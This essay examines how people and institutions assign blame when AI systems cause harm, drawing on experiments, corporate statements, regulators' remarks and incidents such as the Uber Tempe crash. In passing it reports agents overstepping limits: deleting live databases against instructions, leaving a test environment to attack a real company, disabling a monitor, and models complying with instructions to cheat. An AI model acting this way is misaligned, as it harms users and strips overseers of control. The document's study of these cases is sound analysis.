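*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) presented British and American participants with a series of cases about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. In the basic case, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an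 average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI higher on causing the loss (80 to 42) and on being able to foresee it (68 to 38).

The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, using a different group of about 50 people for each version.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
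| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The AI carried out the hacking in every version, but people blamed it more than the user only when it had chosen to hack. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no difference, even though it then wanted money to gain influence over society. Blame apparently depended on who chose the wrongful method. Participants' explanations partly support this. In the basic case, about a quarter mentioned intent or foreseeability, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned that a norm had been broken.

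The user still received a good deal of blame (50) for someone who had asked only for money. Participants may have thought that anyone who gives a powerful system such an open-ended request should expect trouble. This reasoning is close to the main reply to Matthias's responsibility gap.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. A human who chose to hack after the AI had asked only for money received a blame rating of 94, 20 points more than an AI that had made the same choice. A human who hacked on the AI's explicit instruction received 87, about 40 points more than an AI that had obeyed a human, presumably because participants thought the person could have refused. The exact gaps deserve some caution because the researchers recruited the role-swap group separately, and its members were about seven years older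 on average.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, did not find that machines get less blame than people for the same act. Across three studies, they gave 628 participants cases from driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed a party that had broken a norm more than one that had followed it, and the difference was about as large for machines as for humans. This agrees with the basic hacking case, where the user made an innocent request and the AI broke the law, but is harder to reconcile with the role swap.

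Results from other settings are also mixed. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a survey of almost 5,000 people, who put more blame on human drivers than on intelligent cars when both had made mistakes. But Carro and Lagnado report that people judged AI and human therapists about equally in Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, an experiment with 298 participants. The evidence that people blame those who violate norms is therefore strong. It is less certain that people generally blame machines less than humans, and any such difference probably depends on how much freedom they think the machine had.

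### A human and an AI on the same team

Participants in the hacking cases knew exactly who had decided what, but after a real failure people often don't know this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, that left this information out. They concern a team of two that processes loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing shows which member made it. One member is always human, and the other is an AI system for half of the participants and a human colleague for the rest.

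Participants divided responsibility between the human and the AI using one slider, or three whose scores were averaged. A score of 100 assigns all responsibility to the human the study is about. Some participants imagined being that person, and others judged an employee from the outside.

| Mistake and point of view | Human's share beside an AI | Human's share beside a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
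| Discrimination, judging oneself (study 1) | 48 | 41 | 7 |
| Falsified finances, judging another (study 2) | 66 | 51 | 14 |
| Wrong file numbers, judging another (study 2) | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Excessive loans, judging oneself (study 3) | 59 | 48 | 10 |
| Discrimination, judging another (study 4) | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Discrimination, judging oneself (study 4) | 56 | 45 | 10 |

In every comparison, the human took a larger share of the responsibility when paired with an AI than with a human colleague. The self-judgments are the most surprising, because people usually protect themselves and an AI is easy to blame. Even so, participants in study 1 who imagined working with an AI took slightly less than half the responsibility. Their answers also varied more than those of participants paired with a colleague, so the average hides considerable disagreement about how much responsibility an AI teammate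 deserves.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as bound by its instructions and its place in the workflow, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In study 2, participants rated which teammate was freer to decide, and the human scored about 70 when paired with an AI but 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI's presence raised the human's responsibility. Neither feeling threatened by AI (study 3) nor thinking the teammate had a mind (study 4) explained the effect.

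The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and may have made the second answer fit the first. The researchers also never varied how free the AI was. Carro and Lagnado did, and blame shifted as the autonomy explanation predicts, so their experiments support it better than the team studies do.

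An AI can receive most of the blame in a story and still receive less than a person would have in its place. The two sets of results differ mostly because they answer different questions. Carro and Lagnado's basic case compares an AI with an innocent user, and the AI looks like the main culprit. The team studies compare an AI with a human colleague in the same job, and the AI gets between 34% and 52% of the responsibility, where the colleague would have got between 45% and 59%. The role swap makes the same kind of comparison and has a similar result, with an AI at 74 where a human would have got 94.

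For a company's employees, the ambiguous case may matter more. If no record shows whether the loan officer or the AI rejected an applicant, onlookers will tend to put more of the blame on the loan officer, who may have had little control over the system. Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. The slider may exaggerate this tendency because participants could divide blame only between the two teammates, even if they thought the bank or the AI's developer was mainly at fault.

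### Fixed totals and separate ratings

The choice of scale can also change who seems to benefit when people blame an AI. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems human. In one experiment, 101 participants read about a video company whose AI had shown a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. Some read about an AI called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played guitar and could make intentional decisions. The others read about an unnamed algorithm. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Those who read about Tony assigned the AI 10.2% and the company 23.2%, while the others assigned the AI 5.8% and the company 29.5%.

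The company's smaller share of blame does not necessarily mean that Tony took blame away from it. When shares must add up to 100, a rise for one party forces a fall somewhere else, even if nobody thinks better of the party whose share fell. In an earlier experiment, Joo asked 163 participants to rate each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. The human-like AI again received more blame, at 3.0 against 2.4, but the company's rating did not fall. It was slightly higher, at 6.0 against 5.6, a difference that could have been chance.

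Having people divide a fixed total of blame is the right way to predict a verdict, because a jury has to produce percentages that add up to 100. Separate ratings are better for finding out whether the public judges a company less harshly when its AI has a name and a hobby, and Joo found no such benefit to the company.

The evidence that a human-like AI takes blame from its company is thin, even when people must divide a fixed total of blame. Both differences in Tony's case reached the usual level of statistical significance only because Joo used a one-sided test. Joo also described Tony as able to make intentional decisions, so the extra blame may have come more from his apparent freedom than from human details such as his guitar. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* compares humanized and mechanical descriptions of an AI that gave incorrect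 medical advice, and reports no significant effect of the description alone. Among the mock jurors, seeing more of a mind in AI systems also barely predicted blaming the AI, with correlations of about 0.1, but the jurors were asked about systems they used themselves, not the one in the case.

Blame can shift between parties even when the total is not fixed. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the hacking story who had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but participants judged the user less harshly than in the version without a developer, even though the new version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. They rated the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI, although the developer was much further from the harm.

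Splitting the AI into two parts had a similar effect. When the story described a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. The model received 70 and the tool 79. These comparisons again use groups recruited at different times, but a fall of more than 20 points is large. The real agent at PocketOS had the same two parts, Anthropic's model and Anysphere's tool, so how a reporter or lawyer describes such a system could affect how people judge the person who gave it the task.

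Blaming a party is also different from expecting it to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Gabriel Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A jury that divides fault by percentage has to combine the two judgments.

### From written cases to real verdicts

Vignettes make blame easier to study because they state much of what people would dispute in practice. Carro and Lagnado told participants who had chosen to hack. After a real incident, the developer may say that the user's instruction invited the hacking, while the user says that the AI came up with the idea. Small changes in who decided what can reverse the result, so how well a lawyer establishes those facts may matter more than any general attitude to AI.

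The studies also use a narrow range of scenarios. All of Carro and Lagnado's cases involve bank hacking, and all of Nyilasy and colleagues' involve bank loans. The mock jurors judged more varied harms, but in every case one company had both built and deployed the AI, so the experiment did not test how jurors would divide fault between a deployer and a separate developer. The mock jurors also worked alone, for a median of 48 minutes, whereas a real jury hears both sides and then deliberates. During deliberation, a juror who insists that the deployer should answer for its own software might stop the leakage or might fail to persuade anyone.

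Online samples differ from juries too. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree and a long record of approved work on Prolific. Ninety-four of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up, and those who remained had passed tests of arithmetic and reading comprehension. They probably followed instructions better than the average jury would. Joo notes that online participants also tend to be comfortable with technology, and collected data in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few people had ever given an AI a task of their own.

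Nguyen and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the most striking result afterwards. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister theirs, but they found the same effect in all four studies. They also acknowledge that they measured what people say about responsibility rather than how they act on it. Participants who imagined themselves as the loan officer risked nothing by accepting a larger share of the responsibility, whereas a real loan officer might lose a bonus or a job.

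## How people and companies in charge shift blame to the AI

The participants in these experiments had no stake in the failures they judged. But a company whose agent has done damage has a reason to emphasize the AI's role, because its account of the failure may affect whether customers leave, regulators investigate or victims sue.

### The steps of a deflection

Suppose the furniture wholesaler whose agent wrongly paid $48,000 tells its shareholders: "Our AI assistant decided to release a payment. It went outside its normal behavior, and we could not have anticipated this." The statement blames the software by saying it made a decision. It leaves out the people who gave the agent its task and access, so the shareholders don't learn that the agent used the finance director's token, which was valid for any payment, or that the company's rules set no limit. It also presents the outcome as unforeseeable,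 which offers a reason why nobody prevented it.

A fuller account might be, "We let the agent use a token that could pay any amount, and it paid an invoice we did not owe." This is compatible with the claim that the agent decided to pay. A deflection can therefore consist largely of true statements and mislead mainly by what it omits. The weakest part is usually the claim that nobody could have foreseen the failure, since a company that gives software unlimited power to pay can expect a wrong payment sooner or later.

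AB 316 limits what the wholesaler could argue in a California court. Outside court, companies are much freer to describe their failures as they like, as long as they don't deceive customers or investors.

### Stanford, Railway and UnitedHealth

In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center chose which staff would get its first Covid vaccine doses. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, though many residents were treating Covid patients. The list included some administrators and people working from home. At least 100 residents protested. Joo recounts that Stanford's leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms".

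MIT Technology Review then published the algorithm, which was a fairly simple formula that added up points for age, job and public health guidelines, using weights that people had chosen. Residents scored badly because they were mostly young and moved between departments. Anyone who read the finished list could have noticed that it contained almost no residents, although calling the algorithm "complex" implied that nobody could have checked it. Stanford Medicine also took complete responsibility for the errors in a written statement. An institution can thus accept responsibility in general while still attributing the particular mistake to the software.

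After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI". "Rogue" makes the agent the wrongdoer, and "customer" assigns it to someone else. But Cooper also mentioned Railway's part, the missing delay on deletions. His statement would be an accurate short account of what happened without the word "rogue", which judges the agent but doesn't explain the cause.

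UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, has used the opposite defense, saying that its nH Predict algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed against the company in 2023. The families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. The company denies wrongdoing.

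UnitedHealth benefits from emphasizing human judgment because the families accuse it of letting software decide. Stanford's leaders, by contrast, were accused of treating their own staff unfairly, so they benefited from emphasizing the software. UnitedHealth's account may still be true. An investigator could test it by counting how often reviewers departed from the tool's prediction. If they followed it in 998 of 1,000 cases, their approval was probably a formality, but if they overruled it in 300, they were exercising real judgment.

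### Vague goals and cheating

People can prepare to deny responsibility well before a failure, when they give a machine its task. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. Participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents.

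In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second, with 801 people, those assigned a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. The figures below exclude the people who made that choice. Both studies had nearly the same results.

| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
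|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset | About 50% |
| A general goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating makes people uncomfortable because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. A participant who turns a dial toward profit can let the machine decide how to get it, without having to write an explicitly dishonest rule, such as one that turns every two into a six.

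This explanation doesn't cover the whole fall in honesty. Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points with explicit rules, which leave no room for vagueness, and the researchers had not expected this. Handing over the task may itself make cheating easier. The 15% figure also depends on a strict definition. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of seeming honest. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the average rolls reported and when they relabeled the dial, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the result.

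The researchers also expected people to delegate more often when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated regardless of how they had to give instructions. Participants apparently used deniability when they had it but did not seek it out.

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so a third study asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for a machine. By the writers' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, with no significant difference between those for machines and those for humans. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. Most of the gap between raters and writers was in requests for partial cheating, which raters saw in 25% of instructions and writers in 10%. Some raters may have been too suspicious, but some instructions deliberately hinted at cheating without asking for it outright. Scientific American's *People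 Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". If anyone complained, this person could point to the first half of the instruction.

The larger difference was that AI agents obeyed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. In the die-roll study, AI models fully carried out about 95% of instructions to cheat fully. In a later study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. A dishonest manager who uses an AI agent therefore avoids a person who might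 object, and perhaps a witness. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. Without added guardrails, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. The researchers tested a general reminder about fairness, a task-specific reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting them, placing each either in the system prompt or at the end of the participant's instructions. The ban worked best, especially after the participant's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused with any of the three messages in either position, but the other models were harder to stop. In the tax study, most guardrails reduced cheating, though the task-specific reminder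 had no detectable effect in the system prompt.

A company could therefore truthfully say that it had told its AI to be fair, even if the reminder did little to stop users from cheating. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results about people are likely to hold for longer.

None of the participants had to explain themselves afterwards, so the experiments show how people use vague instructions to cheat but not whether they later blame the machine. Evidence on whether people shift blame this way is mixed. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people held AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. But in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies of bank teams, people took more of the blame when working with an AI than with a human colleague.

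### A weaker feeling of control

People who blame the AI may sincerely feel that they were not fully in control. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss of the University of East Anglia on how a virtual partner affects this feeling. In the first experiment, 123 participants watched a shape grow on a screen and had to press a key to stop it before it turned red, or lose many points. They worked either alone or with Bobby, a smiling cartoon face that could also stop the shape but did so only when it became dangerously large. Participants then rated their control over the outcome from 0 to 100.

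Participants reported less control when working with Bobby, an on-screen partner. A second experiment with 102 new participants added a version in which Bobby could watch but not act, and ratings in that version matched those of people working alone. Bobby's ability to act, rather than the face on the screen, seems to have reduced the feeling of control. This suggests that someone who assigns a task to an agent may feel less in charge of the task than someone whose software only offers advice.

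A less direct measure gave the opposite result. Participants also estimated the length of a short interval after the shape stopped, and judged it shorter when Bobby could act. Psychologists treat this shortening as an unconscious sign that people connect an outcome with their own action. Le and her colleagues suggest that the mind keeps closer track of its own actions when someone else might have acted.

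The experiments had no human partner for comparison, and participants rated control rather than blame. They also provide little evidence about organizations. A feeling of reduced control might explain an employee's first reaction to finding a deleted database, but it is a much weaker explanation for a statement that a company's lawyers and press officers drafted over several days.

### Scapegoating or a useful signal

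Many scholars regard blaming a machine as scapegoating, which means shifting blame to a less powerful or less guilty target to protect a more powerful one. Nissenbaum's warning about blaming the computer is part of this tradition. Killoran and Park accept that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that treating it as if it were lets institutions escape blame. But they think scholars are wrong to dismiss the public's tendency to blame AI as irrational. They propose treating this blame as evidence of what failed, and sort it into three kinds.

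| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system or its makers explain too little |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | Software has authority that people should have kept |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The outcome broke a moral or safety norm |

Each kind of blame suggests a different response. People who are confused need better explanations, and people who complain of lost control need to regain the power to intervene. Condemnation may require an organization to reconsider using the system for that purpose at all. Killoran and Park also connect these kinds of blame to the law. They link ignorance to poor transparency and safeguards, for which a developer might be held responsible, and diminished control to an institution's overreliance on automation.

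The Stanford protest supports part of their argument. Residents chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs reading "We don't trust them". They were angry at the formula and also distrusted the people who had used it. An administrator who dismissed the chant as scapegoating would have missed a valid complaint about the scoring.

The argument is less convincing when the speaker is the person accountable for the failure. A nurse who says she couldn't change what the system decided may be reporting a serious fault, and an investigator can check whether she had an override. The same words would be an excuse from the executive who removed the override. Company statements can also make complaints less reliable as evidence. After Stanford's leaders called their algorithms very complex, a complaint that nobody could understand the system might have reflected that description more than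 the formula. Killoran and Park draw their categories from earlier research but don't test whether those categories lead investigators to the right cause.

### Safety frameworks and talk of rogue models

Companies may also talk about rogue models because their own safety policies encourage it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add. OpenAI's framework covers the possibility that a model will undermine its safeguards, and Google DeepMind's covers models that interfere with attempts to shut them down. California's SB 53 counts some kinds of deception by a model against its developer as a critical safety incident. Singhal argues that these documents treat the model as the author of its failures.

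Singhal instead traces a model's judgment to the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and, at some companies, wrote a "constitution" describing how it should behave. People also set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround the model. The French sociologist Bruno Latour described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left. Singhal thinks a model carries human judgment in a similar way, although training can change that judgment into something nobody expected. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its makers have put a conscience into the model, the system's most visible part.

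On this account, a model is "rogue" when it crosses a line that people drew. The same act can violate one company's policy and be allowed under another's. Calling a model rogue tells the public that it crossed the line, but not who drew the line there or who gave the model the means to cross it. Singhal calls this the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the model takes the blame in place of people, "in explanation if not in law". Singhal proposes that incident reports record who decided what, as well as what the model did.

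Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess how companies deploy models and already assign duties within the organization. Singhal replies that a developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. This is a fair criticism of letting developers judge themselves, but it doesn't show that the frameworks cause companies to deflect blame. The argument is conceptual and includes no study of what companies said after incidents.

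The frameworks give companies a vocabulary for describing models as actors, but they can also make it harder to deflect blame. A company that has published a warning that its models might evade control will struggle to call an escape unforeseeable. California's attorney general has used OpenAI's publications in this way. Reports should still describe what models do, because engineers need to know, for example, that a model disabled a monitor. The same report can name the people who gave the model access to the monitor.

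### Ferguson's claim about audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), goes further than Singhal and rejects the idea that agents escape human control. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He replied that in many such cases companies had announced that they had lost control, but audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, also quotes him comparing an agent to a hammer, whose user should suffer the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson sees human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

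In the remarks Bolt quotes, Ferguson did not identify the audit trails. Five days later, a senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI, and METR, which had investigated incidents for the two companies, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Ferguson made the claim before the FTC had issued those demands, though he may have seen some records earlier.

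The claim fits some incidents much better than others.

| Case | Instruction | What the agent did | Did it do as told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online joke Ferguson cited | Hack a website | Hacked that website | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Complete hacking tests | Left the test environment and attacked a real company | Partly |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Do a routine job and follow written safety rules | Deleted the live database | No |
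| A Cursor user's case, December 2025 | Do not run anything | Deleted files | No |

The last two rows are based mainly on Crane's account, but what they describe is not unusual. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a live database while its user had forbidden changes.

Ferguson's claim is true of nearly every incident, but explains little, if "instructed" means only that somebody gave the agent a task. It is false for PocketOS if "instructed" means that somebody ordered the harmful act. Ferguson said "a lot" of cases, so a few exceptions don't refute him, but they show that an audit trail can support a company's statement that its agent disobeyed.

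His conclusion that people should answer for what agents do doesn't depend on the claim about instructions. As at PocketOS, someone can be responsible for an agent's access even if the agent ignored every instruction. The hammer comparison obscures this because an agent, unlike a hammer, can look for another way in when it is blocked. If responsibility depended only on instructions, a careless company could protect itself by telling its agent never to break into anything and then giving it all the company's passwords.

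Ferguson's record suggests that he also cares about what companies know. Brinsa points to his 2024 dissent from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that a supplier whose product has lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it illegally. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. According to the Milwaukee Sun, Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that result in real hacks. These positions are compatible, but they leave many cases unaddressed, such as a deployer who gives an agent harmless instructions but is reckless about what it can access. Brinsa stresses that the Austin remarks are not law.

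### Telling an explanation from an excuse

After an AI agent fails, the person or company in charge may say that the agent ignored its instructions. That may be a true and important explanation, but it is a good excuse only if it also gives a reason to blame them less, for example because they had little control over the agent or could not reasonably have expected the harm. Explanation and excuse are easy to confuse here because the same statement can serve as either.

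Suppose a clinic gives an agent access to a copy of its appointment records, using a token that the supplier's manual describes as read-only. The clinic also keeps a separate backup. The manual is wrong, and the agent deletes the live records. The clinic can fairly say that it had no reason to expect the deletion and that the agent acted against its instructions. If a second clinic gives its agent an administrator's password and keeps no backup, and the agent deletes its records, that clinic can also truthfully say that the agent acted against its instructions, but this is not much of an excuse.

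One way to tell the difference is to add the missing facts and see whether the speaker looks worse. The first clinic looks better once we know about the read-only label and the backup, but adding the password makes the second look worse, which suggests that leaving it out protected the clinic. Stanford's explanation also looks worse, because knowing that people chose the weights makes the error seem more preventable. Cooper's statement does better on this test because it already included Railway's missing delay.

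How suspicious an omission is also depends on when the company makes it. On the first day, a company may know that its agent deleted something but not how the agent got the password, so it can reasonably leave the password out of that day's statement. The same omission is much more suspicious in the final report, after the company has read its logs.

### How common deflection is

Nobody appears to have counted how often companies blame their AI systems after a failure. Killoran and Park say that institutional evasion is increasingly visible in harms involving agents, but they give examples, not a rate. The autonomy defense seems to have been rare in court, but that is little evidence of how often companies use it in public statements, which cost less to make than a legal defense and are rarely subject to cross-examination.

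Companies also respond in other ways. Anysphere and Anthropic apparently stayed silent about PocketOS. When a report linked two outages in Amazon's cloud service to an AI coding agent, Amazon called both user error, according to the headline of an article that Killoran and Park cite.

A useful count of how often companies blame the AI would start with a sample of incidents, including those in which the company said nothing. Researchers would compare each company's first and final statements with the logs, and record whether it had disclosed who gave the agent its task and access. Counting headlines would exaggerate the problem, because reporters and members of the public often choose the word "rogue" themselves.

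## How blame falls on the human closest to the agent

A company that wants to protect the reputation of its AI system can blame the person who was using or supervising it. That person is easy to identify, may have been the last one able to prevent the harm, and has often made a real mistake. It is harder to decide how much that mistake contributed to the failure.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the technology is protected at the operator's expense.

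Operators are most likely to be blamed when they have formal authority over a system but lack the information, time or practice to use it. The risk is greater still when a company benefits from calling the failure human error, because its product then seems sound. Elish writes that this can also happen by accident, partly because reporters look for a cause before investigators have found one.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring it. One pilot raised the nose, although a stalling plane needs its nose lowered. The angle soon became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid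 again and the warning restarted. American headlines emphasized the pilots' confusion. A typical report mentioned only later that Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Rules can place blame on the closest human in advance. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

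Elish treats the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a counterexample to the moral crumple zone. The machine's display showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians could not have known of the fault. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced them to the software. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicized accident, when the operator's actions are visible but the design faults may not be.

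An operator who had real control and misused it may deserve criticism, so not every operator who takes the blame is a moral crumple zone. The fatal crash of an Uber test car is a difficult case because the operator behaved badly and the company had also made the accident much more likely.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and video. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

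| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an imminent collision and held back its brakes for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
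| 0.02 | Too late to act | Began to steer away |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although it trained its operators to watch for them. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber intended the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. After the delay, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not merely to reduce its severity.

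The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, against company policy. She was looking down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's definition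 suggests.

But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. Research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had originally put two operators in each car, but removed one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the remaining operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber knew that operators were using their phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

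The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls this ranking surprising, since the NTSB accepted that monitoring automation makes people less vigilant. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports from civil damages cases, but a reader could easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict on Vasquez.

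Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

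It was fair to blame Vasquez for watching a show when her job was to watch the road, but it is much harder to defend convicting only her when she had almost no say over how Uber ran its tests. She may have been the only person convicted partly because a jury can easily understand a phone streaming a show, while the decisions that weakened Uber's safeguards were spread across many people. Uber's later changes show how much the company could have done. It put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and changed its software to account for people outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg, regardless of what the operator was doing.

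### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon also blamed human error for an outage involving one of its AI agents. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

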